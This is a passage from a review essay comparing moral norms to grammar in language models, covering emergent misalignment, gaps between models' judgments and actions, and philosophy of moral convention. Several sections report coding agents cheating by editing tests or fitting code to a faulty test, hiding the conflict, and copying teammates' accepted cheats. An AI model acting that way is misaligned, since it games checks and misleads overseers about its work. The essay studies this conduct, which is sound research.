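The order of training may matter too. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would train one language model first on human feedback and then on rewards for finishing tasks, and another in the reverse order. The comparison would show whether a rule learned early survives later pressure to break it, and how much feedback it takes to undo a bad habit.

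### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad conduct can change its behaviour more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not occur when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have responded to what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

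*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in many fields. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. Further training on only 200 harmless examples completely removed the effect from a model trained on insecure code.

Breaches of taste can have a similar effect. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmless statements of unpopular artistic tastes, and the models then gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions. Further tests indicated that the tastes' unpopularity caused this. *Position* (2026) repeated the experiment and classified 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. After training on crude but harmless remarks about excrement, the figure was 47 of 1,039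 (4.5%). Another group had found a rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code.

These results fit the finding that models judge morals and manners with largely the same components, since pushing a model toward bad taste might also push it toward bad conduct. They also fit the idea that the model adopts a character, because people in stories and on the internet who are offensive in one way are often offensive in others. Readers discussing *will any crap cause emergent misalignment* suggested instead that any unusual training partly erases earlier safety training. That would not explain why training on insecure code had no such effect when the user had requested the code, or why Woodruff found that unpopularity mattered.

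Some of the measured spread may be an artifact of grading, because most of these studies use another language model to identify misaligned answers. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that such models gave lower scores to answers with swear words even when instructed to consider only the content. A model that has learned to swear could therefore appear more misaligned than it is. The swearing model did change in other ways, but its character differed from that of models trained on insecure code.

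The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict from the model's activations before the narrow training which questions would get bad answers afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight models and finds that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

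For comparison, a researcher could fine-tune a model on kind, accurate answers full of grammatical agreement errors, then test its grammar and conduct. If only its grammar got worse, that would suggest that models separate grammar, unlike taste, from other standards. If its conduct got worse too, the effect would look less like moral corruption and more like a general response to text that most readers would disapprove of.

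## Whether a model's judgments predict its conduct

A model that has learned grammar shows it in every sentence it writes. If it uses a singular verb after "the key to the cabinets", it has followed the agreement rule, however it would answer a question about the rule. With most other norms, judging an act is separate from doing it, so a model can rate cheating as wrong in one conversation and cheat in the next.

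Models' answers to questions about grammar have often made them look worse than they are. Early OpenAI models accepted many ungrammatical sentences when asked about them, although models almost never write such sentences. Answers about conduct mostly make models look better than they are. Mistral-7B chose the moral action in more than nine out of ten stories, but it was picking between two descriptions, and its choice had no consequences.

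### Endorsing a shortcut and taking one

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven models about workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing software test as skipped so that the results look clean. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration.

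Five of the models then worked as agents on 20 small programming tasks, reading files, writing code and running tests themselves. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes, ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code that passed the contradictory one.

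Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol had endorsed no shortcuts when asked. The models' answers to the dilemmas were so nearly identical that no one could have used them to tell the models that cheated from the two that never did.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often GPT-5.6 Sol did something it would have judged wrong. The researchers told agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts, so some agents may have thought passing the tests was the real instruction. The ambiguity is less of an excuse for failing to disclose the conflict, because the three models that cheated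 recognised it in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) includes similar examples from games, in which models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning and then break them. An ordinary grammatical mistake is different, because a speaker who says "the key to the cabinets are" has usually lost track of the subject.

### The same dilemma from outside and inside

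A fairer comparison uses the same case for the judgment and the action. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had Claude and GPT models write 248 scenarios in two versions each. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. The model either read about Dana and judged what she should do, or read "You are Dana" and chose an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. As Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

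Part of such a gap could come from the change of wording, so each scenario had a twin with no bonus or other incentive. This is the two-by-two design that linguists use for sentences. The table shows the average probability that OLMo-3 gave to the wrong option. It covers 136 scenarios in which the model's judgment was stable and it broke the norm at least 15% of the time:

| | Acting | Judging |
|---|---|---|
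| With the incentive | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Without the incentive | 0.28 | 0.16 |

(0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06

The incentive therefore widened the gap by about 6 percentage points (5.4 before rounding). The other 12 points were present without an incentive, perhaps because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. Based on its most frequent choice in each scenario, OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in 19% of the scenarios with an incentive and 10% of the matched scenarios without one. This rose to 58% when the prompt ordered it to break the norm.

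These rates come from scenarios selected because OLMo-3 often broke the norm in them. Over the full set of 586 scenarios, the incentive widened the gap by only 1.8 points for OLMo-3 and 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B was tested without the reasoning it normally does before answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from their later training.

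When OLMo-3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions came closer to their own judgments. But reasoning mainly made OLMo-3 follow stated rules. In a separate set of scenarios, where obeying a written rule would harm someone who was not present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 toward the rule. Reasoning also doesn't always close the gap between judgment and conduct. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that models often wrote dialogue that didn't match the values they had expressed, even after explicit reasoning.

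The gaps in these scenarios are much smaller than the one between GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and its code, but both the models and the tasks differ. OLMo-3 "acted" by choosing a letter from a list that included an honest option, which is close to answering a question, whereas a coding agent has to notice for itself that a norm applies. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply once models work as agents.

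### Models' predictions about themselves

Researchers can also ask a model what it would do, rather than what is right. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour in nine tests and 12 model configurations. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Predictions based on a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

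The models' predictions were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.28, when they were asked about capable AI agents in general rather than themselves. The predictions evidently reflected some information about how AI systems behave, but little that was specific to the model making them. Averaging how the other models had behaved gave a correlation of 0.53. The models also predicted about 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

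Other comparisons find a somewhat closer match. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered 23 multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour. Their answers matched their most frequent behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that six models' actions matched their stated values poorly, and that the size of the gap varied by culture and topic.

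Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement between judgments and conduct in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred and, in separate conversations, had the models advise a user where to donate. The preferences and the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, but advising someone to donate to an organisation is very close to saying that one prefers it. When the models instead answered reading questions to win money for a recipient, two did slightly better for those they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no difference. The preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required the models to work as agents.

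How well a model's answers match its behaviour also depends on whether it can see those answers. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward specific behaviours, then tested those behaviours. Within one conversation, the answers predicted risk-taking, honesty about confidence and giving in to social pressure with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. In separate conversations, most of the agreement disappeared, especially for giving in to pressure. A model that can see its earlier answer may simply act consistently with it, and models in ordinary use have rarely just answered questions about their intentions.

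### Cheating among teammates

In all these experiments, each model worked without seeing how other models did the same task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model. As in Ozer and Nti's study, the agents wrote programs that had to pass a faulty test. But Vaid explicitly told them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

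When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Those records came from live teammates, so some of the difference could be because certain problems are easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the records. When agents could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. Luna's 44% was probably due to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported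 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that the cheat was approved and how to do it. Approval matters, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, even though the code stayed the same. The method seems to matter too, since 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

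Vaid also put a single cheater into networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating, but they worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

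Cheating could carry over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, versus 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

About four-fifths of the agents ran the same model, and every task was a programming problem, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Vaid also did not ask the agents whether cheating was wrong. But under the same written rule, the same model cheated rarely or almost always depending on what its teammates had done, so no single rating of cheating could have predicted both results.

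### How speakers adapt to each other

People adapt to each other's speech in a similar way. Friends pick up each other's phrases, and someone who moves to another region may begin to use its grammar without deciding to. The usage people hear around them can easily outweigh a rule they learned at school. Vaid compares the agents to people who follow a descriptive norm (what they see members of a group do) even when it conflicts with a stated rule.

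Unlike a cheat, a construction becomes correct in a variety of a language if enough of its speakers adopt it, so a newcomer who copies it has learned a norm. An agent that copied a cheat had broken a norm even if every agent in its team cheated, because the instructions still prohibited it and the program still did the wrong thing. Some etiquette is more like language, since leaving the office at five becomes acceptable once everybody does it.

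The agents also had something to gain by cheating, because it was the only way to pass. A model seldom gains anything by writing an ungrammatical phrase like "the key to the cabinets are", which may be much of the reason that models apply their knowledge of grammar so reliably when they write. This suggests that models will follow a norm least reliably where breaking it helps them finish a task.

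### Norms for people and norms for models

A model that always followed the norms it had learned might still not behave as people want, because people may apply different norms to models than to each other. In Niszczota and Antoniou's experiment on dividing £10, British participants rated an equal split the most appropriate division whether a person or a language model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 possible divisions, including the equal one, less appropriate when a model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the equal split was rated about 0.2 points lower for a model, a little under a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. The difference between the ratings for models and people was larger for divisions that favoured the model's user than for those that favoured the recipient.

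A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. Participants considered it just as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money if a model had made it. The researchers had expected this difference mainly for stingy offers.

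These effects are small, and some of them may reflect a dislike of delegation rather than of models. Still, a model that has learned from text how a person should divide money has not necessarily learned how people think a model should do it. The difference could be larger in other situations. A friend may comfort a mourner by mentioning their own father's death, but the same statement from a model would be false. Grammatical rules don't depend on the writer in this way, since a verb must agree with its subject whoever writes the sentence.

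### Testing conduct

Most tests of models' ethics have not addressed either problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one had models give verdicts on cases, and 66 used fixed sets of cases. Only two placed models in situations where their choices affected what happened next. All but eight posed problems that a human would face, which leaves out most questions about how a model in particular should behave.

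The survey probably makes research on conduct look rarer than it is, because Snoswell and colleagues were looking for tests of moral understanding and left out some papers that dealt only with alignment. Their search also ended in July 2025, before most of the experiments on cheating agents. They fault nearly all the papers for describing cases in a few sentences that already picked out the morally relevant facts. An agent at work has to find those facts among ordinary files and messages, and it may break a norm because it never noticed that one applied.

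A rating test can show whether a model knows a norm. To find out whether the model complies with it, researchers have to give the model a task in which breaking the norm would help, and watch what it does. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) changes the question from "Is it right to report?" to "Do you report?", which comes closer to testing compliance, but the model is still only answering a question.

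Conduct alone can be hard to interpret, so tests of judgment and conduct work best together. If a model cheats, asking it to judge the same case in a separate conversation helps show whether it knew that cheating was wrong. A version of the task that states the priorities clearly, like the one Ozer and Nti added, shows whether the model had misunderstood the instructions. For models that will work in teams, researchers should also include honest and dishonest work by other agents, since a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group.

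A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Reblitz-Richardson found that presenting the scenarios as a safety evaluation narrowed OLMo-3's gap between acting and judging by only about 1 percentage point when nothing was at stake, and did not detectably change the effect of the incentive. But OLMo-3 is a small model, and larger ones may respond more strongly to signs of a test.

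## Whether competent judges can be wrong

Any test of a model's judgment or conduct needs a standard of correctness. For grammar, the considered agreement of competent speakers is that standard. Agreement does not seem to be enough for morality, since a society that unanimously accepted slavery could still be wrong. A model that matched that society's ratings perfectly would have learned its members' moral views without learning whether those views are right.

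### Who counts as competent

A competent speaker is someone who has acquired the language. Competent speakers can all briefly make the same mistake. Most people accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" when they first hear it, but once they think about it, they find that they can't say what it means and correct their own mistake.

Reflection did not correct the acceptance of slavery so quickly. Aristotle thought carefully about slavery and defended it. A defender of the parallel with grammar can reply that slaveholders were not competent moral judges. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls proposed that such a judge needs normal intelligence, knowledge of the world, a willingness to reconsider, and a sympathetic understanding of other people's interests. He left the judge's moral opinions off the list because including them would assume the answers. Few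 slaveholders would have met the requirement of sympathy. Acceptance of slavery was also not universal in slaveholding societies, if enslaved people are counted.

This reply may save the idea that competent judges get morality right, but it makes moral judgment much less like grammatical judgment. Nearly every adult is competent in a native language, so a linguist can recruit raters online. Nobody knows how to recruit a sample of Rawls's judges, or whether they would agree. Leaving people out of the sample also matters more in a moral survey. A linguist who omits the speakers of one dialect can still describe everyone else's grammar correctly, but a moral survey that omits enslaved people leaves out those who know most about what slavery does.

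### Schoolbook rules, manners and moral conventions

Linguists do not take prescriptive grammar, which tells people how they ought to speak, as evidence that a whole population can be wrong about its own language. Many English teachers have condemned ending a sentence with a preposition, although almost everyone does it. Linguists regard the ban as something like etiquette for formal writing, so a job applicant who ignores it may make a bad impression but has still written grammatical English.

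A group's practice largely settles what counts as polite, as it does what counts as grammatical, but people can object to the group's manners on other grounds. Victorians expected a widow to stay away from parties for a year or more. A critic could agree that this was good manners and still call it cruel. People can likewise dislike "he" as a word for a person of either sex without denying that the usage is grammatical. But calling a moral rule cruel is a moral criticism, so it counts against the rule itself.

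In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that rules of etiquette, like moral rules, apply even to people who don't care about them, so this does not distinguish the two. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to a guest who finds it silly. Subject-verb agreement likewise applies to a writer who doesn't care about grammar. Yet few people would say that the guest must therefore have a reason to comply. Foot concluded that the unconditional wording of moral rules does not prove that everyone has a reason to obey them either. She suspected that morality feels inescapable partly because people teach it so strictly.

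Foot held that a person who rejects morality may be a villain without being irrational. She later abandoned this view of moral reasons, but even if it was right, it concerns whether a rule gives everyone a reason to act, not whether a majority can make the rule correct. On her earlier view, a slaveholder could be a villain without being irrational, even in a town where everyone approved of slavery.

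The hardest case is the view that morality is a convention. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that when we say a person morally ought to do something, we presuppose an agreement that the person shares. "You ought to free your slaves" might then not apply to a slaveholder who shares no relevant agreement, much as the rules of English do not apply to someone speaking Japanese. But Harman allowed outsiders to call such a person evil.

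Conventionalists can also explain how most of a society could be wrong. People may agree on a general principle and overlook what follows from it. Opponents of American slavery, for example, argued that it violated the principles of the Declaration of Independence, which many slaveholders revered. On this view, a society is safe from error only if it agrees on its principles and all their consequences, and few societies do.

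### Turiel's questions

From an early age, people treat some rules as more than local custom. The psychologist Elliot Turiel began to study this in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that young children see all rules as imposed by adults. Turiel told children about somebody breaking a rule and asked whether the act would still be wrong in another place or time (generality), and whether it would still be wrong if a teacher or other authority allowed it (independence from authority). He also asked why it was wrong. Many versions of the test add a question about how serious the breach is.

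Most children distinguish the two kinds of rule by their fourth birthday. They say hitting is wrong even if the teacher permits it, and wrong in other schools too, because it hurts. They think wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the teacher changes the rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* likewise reports that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even where adults permit it.

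Grammar does not fit either of Turiel's categories:

| | If an authority allowed it | If another community did it |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing pyjamas to school | Acceptable | Acceptable there |
| Saying "The cats annoys Tim" | Still ungrammatical in standard English | Grammatical there |
| Hitting a classmate | Still wrong | Still wrong there |

Whether a sentence is grammatical depends on how a community speaks, so a teacher cannot make it grammatical by permitting it. Much everyday etiquette probably works the same way. A head teacher can abolish a dress code, but nobody has the authority to make belching in a lift polite. A test that checks only whether an authority can change a rule could therefore misclassify a rule of grammar or manners as a moral one.

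Turiel's questions identify which judgments people treat as moral but do not show that those judgments are true, although researchers sometimes write as if they did. A slaveholder who thought slavery was just in every country, whatever the law said, would give answers that classify his judgment as moral.

### Evidence against a sharp divide

Most of the early studies used playground offences, and results from other cases are less clear. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Hindus also judged it a serious moral offence for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, but the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the groups disagreed about facts. The Hindus believed that the meal would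 harm the father by keeping his soul from salvation.

To address this reply, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues used shocking acts that seemed harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, a poor Brazilian city, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, and social class mattered more than city. But Haidt did not ask about authority, and he asked whether the person deserved punishment, which people may also want for breaches of convention. In two later studies that followed Turiel's questions more closely, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues found that participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they themselves called harmless.

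Disgust may have a similar effect. Shaun Nichols asked American students about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. Many thought this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, but did not think it would be wrong everywhere. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the study, 71% of participants said the spitting affected the other guests badly, and these participants were more likely than the rest to object despite the hosts' permission. Perceived harm could therefore explain much of Nichols's result.

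People's judgments of harmful acts do not always fit the moral pattern either. Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked adults about offences such as whipping and slavery, and found that permission or a distant setting often changed their verdict. Ben Fraser objected that the experiment had also changed other things. Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, replied that the results had held up in a better-controlled experiment. Daniel Fessler and colleagues later found that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away.

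Seriousness is a particularly poor guide. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional offences for how serious children thought they were, the children no longer distinguished the two in their other answers. The evidence from psychopaths, which Prinz used to argue that moral judgment needs emotion, has also weakened. James Blair's original study had only ten psychopaths. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders separated moral from conventional offences.

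People evidently treat hitting differently from wearing pyjamas, but generality, independence from authority and seriousness do not always go together. Researchers studying how a model treats a norm should therefore report its answers about each of the three separately.

### Turiel's questions and AI

Nobody seems to have put Turiel's full set of questions to a language model. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes nearest, by comparing how severely models and people rate violations in short scenarios. Most models gave breaches of social convention an average score near zero, while Grok and Meta's models rated them at least as severely as people did. On average, the models judged harm, unfairness and violations of liberty more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity less severely. Most models therefore give very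 different scores to cruelty and bad manners, even though Liga and colleagues found that smaller models use much of the same machinery to judge both.

It would be easy to run the test by prompting a model. A researcher could ask about pyjamas and hitting, each with and without the teacher's permission, and compare how much the permission changes the answers. The cases would have to be new, though, because models have probably read about Turiel's. A model could also fail the test for other reasons. Royzman and colleagues found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. These people may have had trouble imagining the changed situation, and a small model could too.

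Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people it talked to on Twitter, was posting hateful messages within a day of its release in 2016. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that any system that takes all its norms from data is right about morality only by luck, since it would have learned the opposite from opposite data. Olson proposes a more demanding test, in which a system is trained on correct verdicts and then trained again on reversed ones. The second training should reverse its verdicts on conventions but not on moral offences.

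In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) tried this with a program that stores norms as logical statements, not with a language model. They collected 133 descriptions of offences from earlier studies, of which 109 were distinct (34 moral and 75 conventional). They then told the program that every offence, including hitting people and eating with one's fingers, was obligatory. One version of the program had only this evidence, while the other also had five built-in principles, which forbade harm, unfairness, restricting freedom and blocking access to resources, and required helping others.

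The version with principles could infer that kicking a dog is wrong because a dog can be harmed and kicking harms it. No amount of contrary evidence could change this verdict. After the reversed training, this version still judged the moral cases correctly but adopted the reversed conventions.

The program succeeded partly because Olson and Forbus changed labels to fit their principles where earlier studies disagreed about whether an offence was moral or conventional. More importantly, resisting bad data is only a virtue if the principles are good. A program with a built-in principle of racial hierarchy would resist contrary data just as strongly. Olson admits that such principles could look like mere commands from whoever wrote them, but argues that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. Olson's later thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, develops a way for a system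 to decide when it can safely adopt other agents' norms.

### Norms as shared approval and disapproval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for treating morality like grammar. They model people as if each had a language model in the brain. In this model, a person usually decides what to do by completing a pattern from the present situation and memories of what others have done and said in similar ones.

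A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. People who answer the phone with "hello" would say something else if they had always heard something else. In a simplified form of the theory's notation, let *o* be the ringing phone, *a* the word "hello" and *m* a person's memory. Let *m*′ be the same memory with every "hello" replaced by another greeting, *b*. The person is sensitive to convention if

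P(a | o, m′) < P(a | o, m) and P(a | o, m′) < P(b | o, m′)

So changing the memories makes "hello" less likely than before, and less likely than the new greeting.

Norms also require approval and disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctions. Let *m*″ be a memory to which somebody's disapproval of *a* has been added. A person is sensitive to sanctions if

P(a | o, m″) < P(a | o, m)

Disapproval can change a person's behavior even when it is aimed at someone else. Someone who hears relatives complain about a guest laughing at a funeral becomes less likely to laugh at the next one. A norm exists when people across a society, including strangers, approve and disapprove of the same things because others do.

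The theory has no separate category for moral norms. According to Leibo and colleagues, people who call a norm moral are claiming that it should take priority over other norms and apply very widely, perhaps to everyone. Calling a norm moral is itself a way of expressing approval or disapproval. People come to feel that their most deeply learned norms are unconditional, which would explain why children say that hitting is wrong even with permission. The theory would also explain why people are often sure of a verdict they can't justify, as Hauser and colleagues found with trolley problems, because they would have learned the verdict from many examples and never had a rule to state. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, Leibo and colleagues add that people do not easily notice which parts of their morality other cultures share.

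This is a good account of how people could learn norms, so it is unsurprising that a system trained on text can learn them too. It is less good at explaining people who reject their own society's norms. Leibo and colleagues hold that calling something moral means asserting that the community approves of it. But an abolitionist in a slaveholding town who says that slavery is immoral knows that the community approves of it. The statement makes more sense as an attempt to change what people approve of, but the theory still needs to explain what would justify that attempt.

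A new grammatical construction becomes correct once enough speakers adopt it. If morality worked the same way, abolitionists would have been mistaken about slavery until the majority agreed with them. But people who changed their minds about slavery usually thought it had been wrong all along, not that it had just become wrong.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish what a society finds appropriate from what is good. They give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate and now abhor. They also cite research showing that women do more than their share of necessary but unrewarding tasks at work, partly because others expect them to volunteer. They judge norms by how well they help people who disagree to live and flourish together, and they allow that some norms against harm may be necessary for any stable society. By that standard, a norm that everyone accepts can still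 be bad, so even on their theory, a rating of appropriateness cannot show that a norm is good.

### Revising judgments to fit principles

Rawls compared moral philosophy with the study of grammar, but his method of reflective equilibrium also shows where they differ. A person starts with judgments about cases and looks for principles that fit them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person may give up either one, and continues until their judgments and principles agree. Suppose a slaveholder believes that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, but also that people born to enslaved mothers should remain enslaved. On noticing the conflict, the slaveholder might reject the principle or might conclude that slavery is wrong.

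A linguist has no such choice and has to revise an attractive principle if it rules out a sentence that speakers accept on reflection. Linguists do set aside some judgments, such as the rejection of the sentence about the cat, the dog and the man, but they need independent evidence that memory limits misled the speakers, and the elegance of a theory is not enough. Rawls noticed the difference, writing in *A Theory of Justice* that we would not expect a theory of grammar to change our sense of correct grammar very much, though he did not think it inconceivable.

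The philosopher Norman Daniels criticized the comparison between moral and grammatical judgments in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979) and *On Some Methods of Ethics and Linguistics* (1980). In what he called narrow reflective equilibrium, people look for the principles that best fit their existing judgments, which they revise only slightly. The result resembles a grammar because it describes their moral sense. In wide reflective equilibrium, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about matters such as what a person is and how societies work. These can overturn even firmly held judgments. The study of syntax has no equivalent, because linguists want to describe speakers' grammar, not improve it.

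Wide reflective equilibrium does not guarantee the truth. Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs consistent does not make them credible if they had no credibility to start with. Someone who begins with enough prejudice might end up with prejudices that are consistent with each other. But the method allows a person to discover a moral mistake that nobody else has noticed, which is impossible if the majority's ratings are the standard.

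### What agreement with raters can establish

Americans' ratings are the right standard for testing a model on American manners, because they are evidence of the norms themselves. So the models were wrong about reading in church. On a moral question, however, ratings show only what the raters believe. Olson's paper distinguishes between asking a model what a given population thinks people should do and asking for the model's own judgment of what they should do. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 only the first question.

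Agreement among raters is still some evidence that a model is wrong. If people from many societies, including those whom a practice affects, condemn it after reflection, a model that approves of it is more likely to be mistaken than they are. This evidence is weaker when the raters come from one society or benefit from the practice, so benchmark developers should report who the raters were.

Judgments can be tested for consistency without knowing which ones are right. Yu and colleagues cite work by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorsed and their judgments of particular cases. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research, reports low moral consistency and describes how models fit their justifications to the political identity mentioned in a prompt. Models' scores on a test of mature moral reasoning also fell when researchers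 changed the language or wording. Such results count against a model because contradictory judgments of the same case can't both be right. But a model could consistently defend slavery, so passing a consistency test is little evidence that its judgments are right.

Researchers can also judge a model's reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare moral judgment with arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. They therefore asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to identify the relevant features of a moral case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help.

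In the first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published cases, without being asked whether they shared the verdict. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The human answers were a fairly strong comparison, because the researchers had picked the best of four to six for each case. The differences were small, though. Kilov and colleagues gave each model a score, β, with the human answers at zero, so the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer is

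1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's score for identifying relevant features was 0.33, which means that raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

The published cases already highlighted most of the relevant facts. In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. These models are now old, but the contrast is a good reason to test newer ones on cases that include irrelevant facts.

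Judging reasons is also open to majority error, because somebody has to decide which reasons are good, and a proslavery audience might well have admired a proslavery essay. In the first experiment, about 72% of raters on average chose the more popular of two answers, but random choices would have produced a little over 60%. People may also prefer fluent writing. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants preferred a computer's explanations to people's, more strongly for moral offences than for breaches of convention. Still, people can often agree more easily that an argument ignores a relevant fact than they can about its conclusion.

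The alternative closest to reflective equilibrium is to see how a model responds to argument. A researcher could find two cases that a model judges differently, point out that they seem alike in every relevant way, and ask it to reconsider. The model could change either verdict or identify a difference that the researcher had missed. Because models often give way to any objection, the test needs a comparison in which the user merely insists that the model is wrong:

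responsiveness = P(revises | relevant argument) − P(revises | mere insistence)

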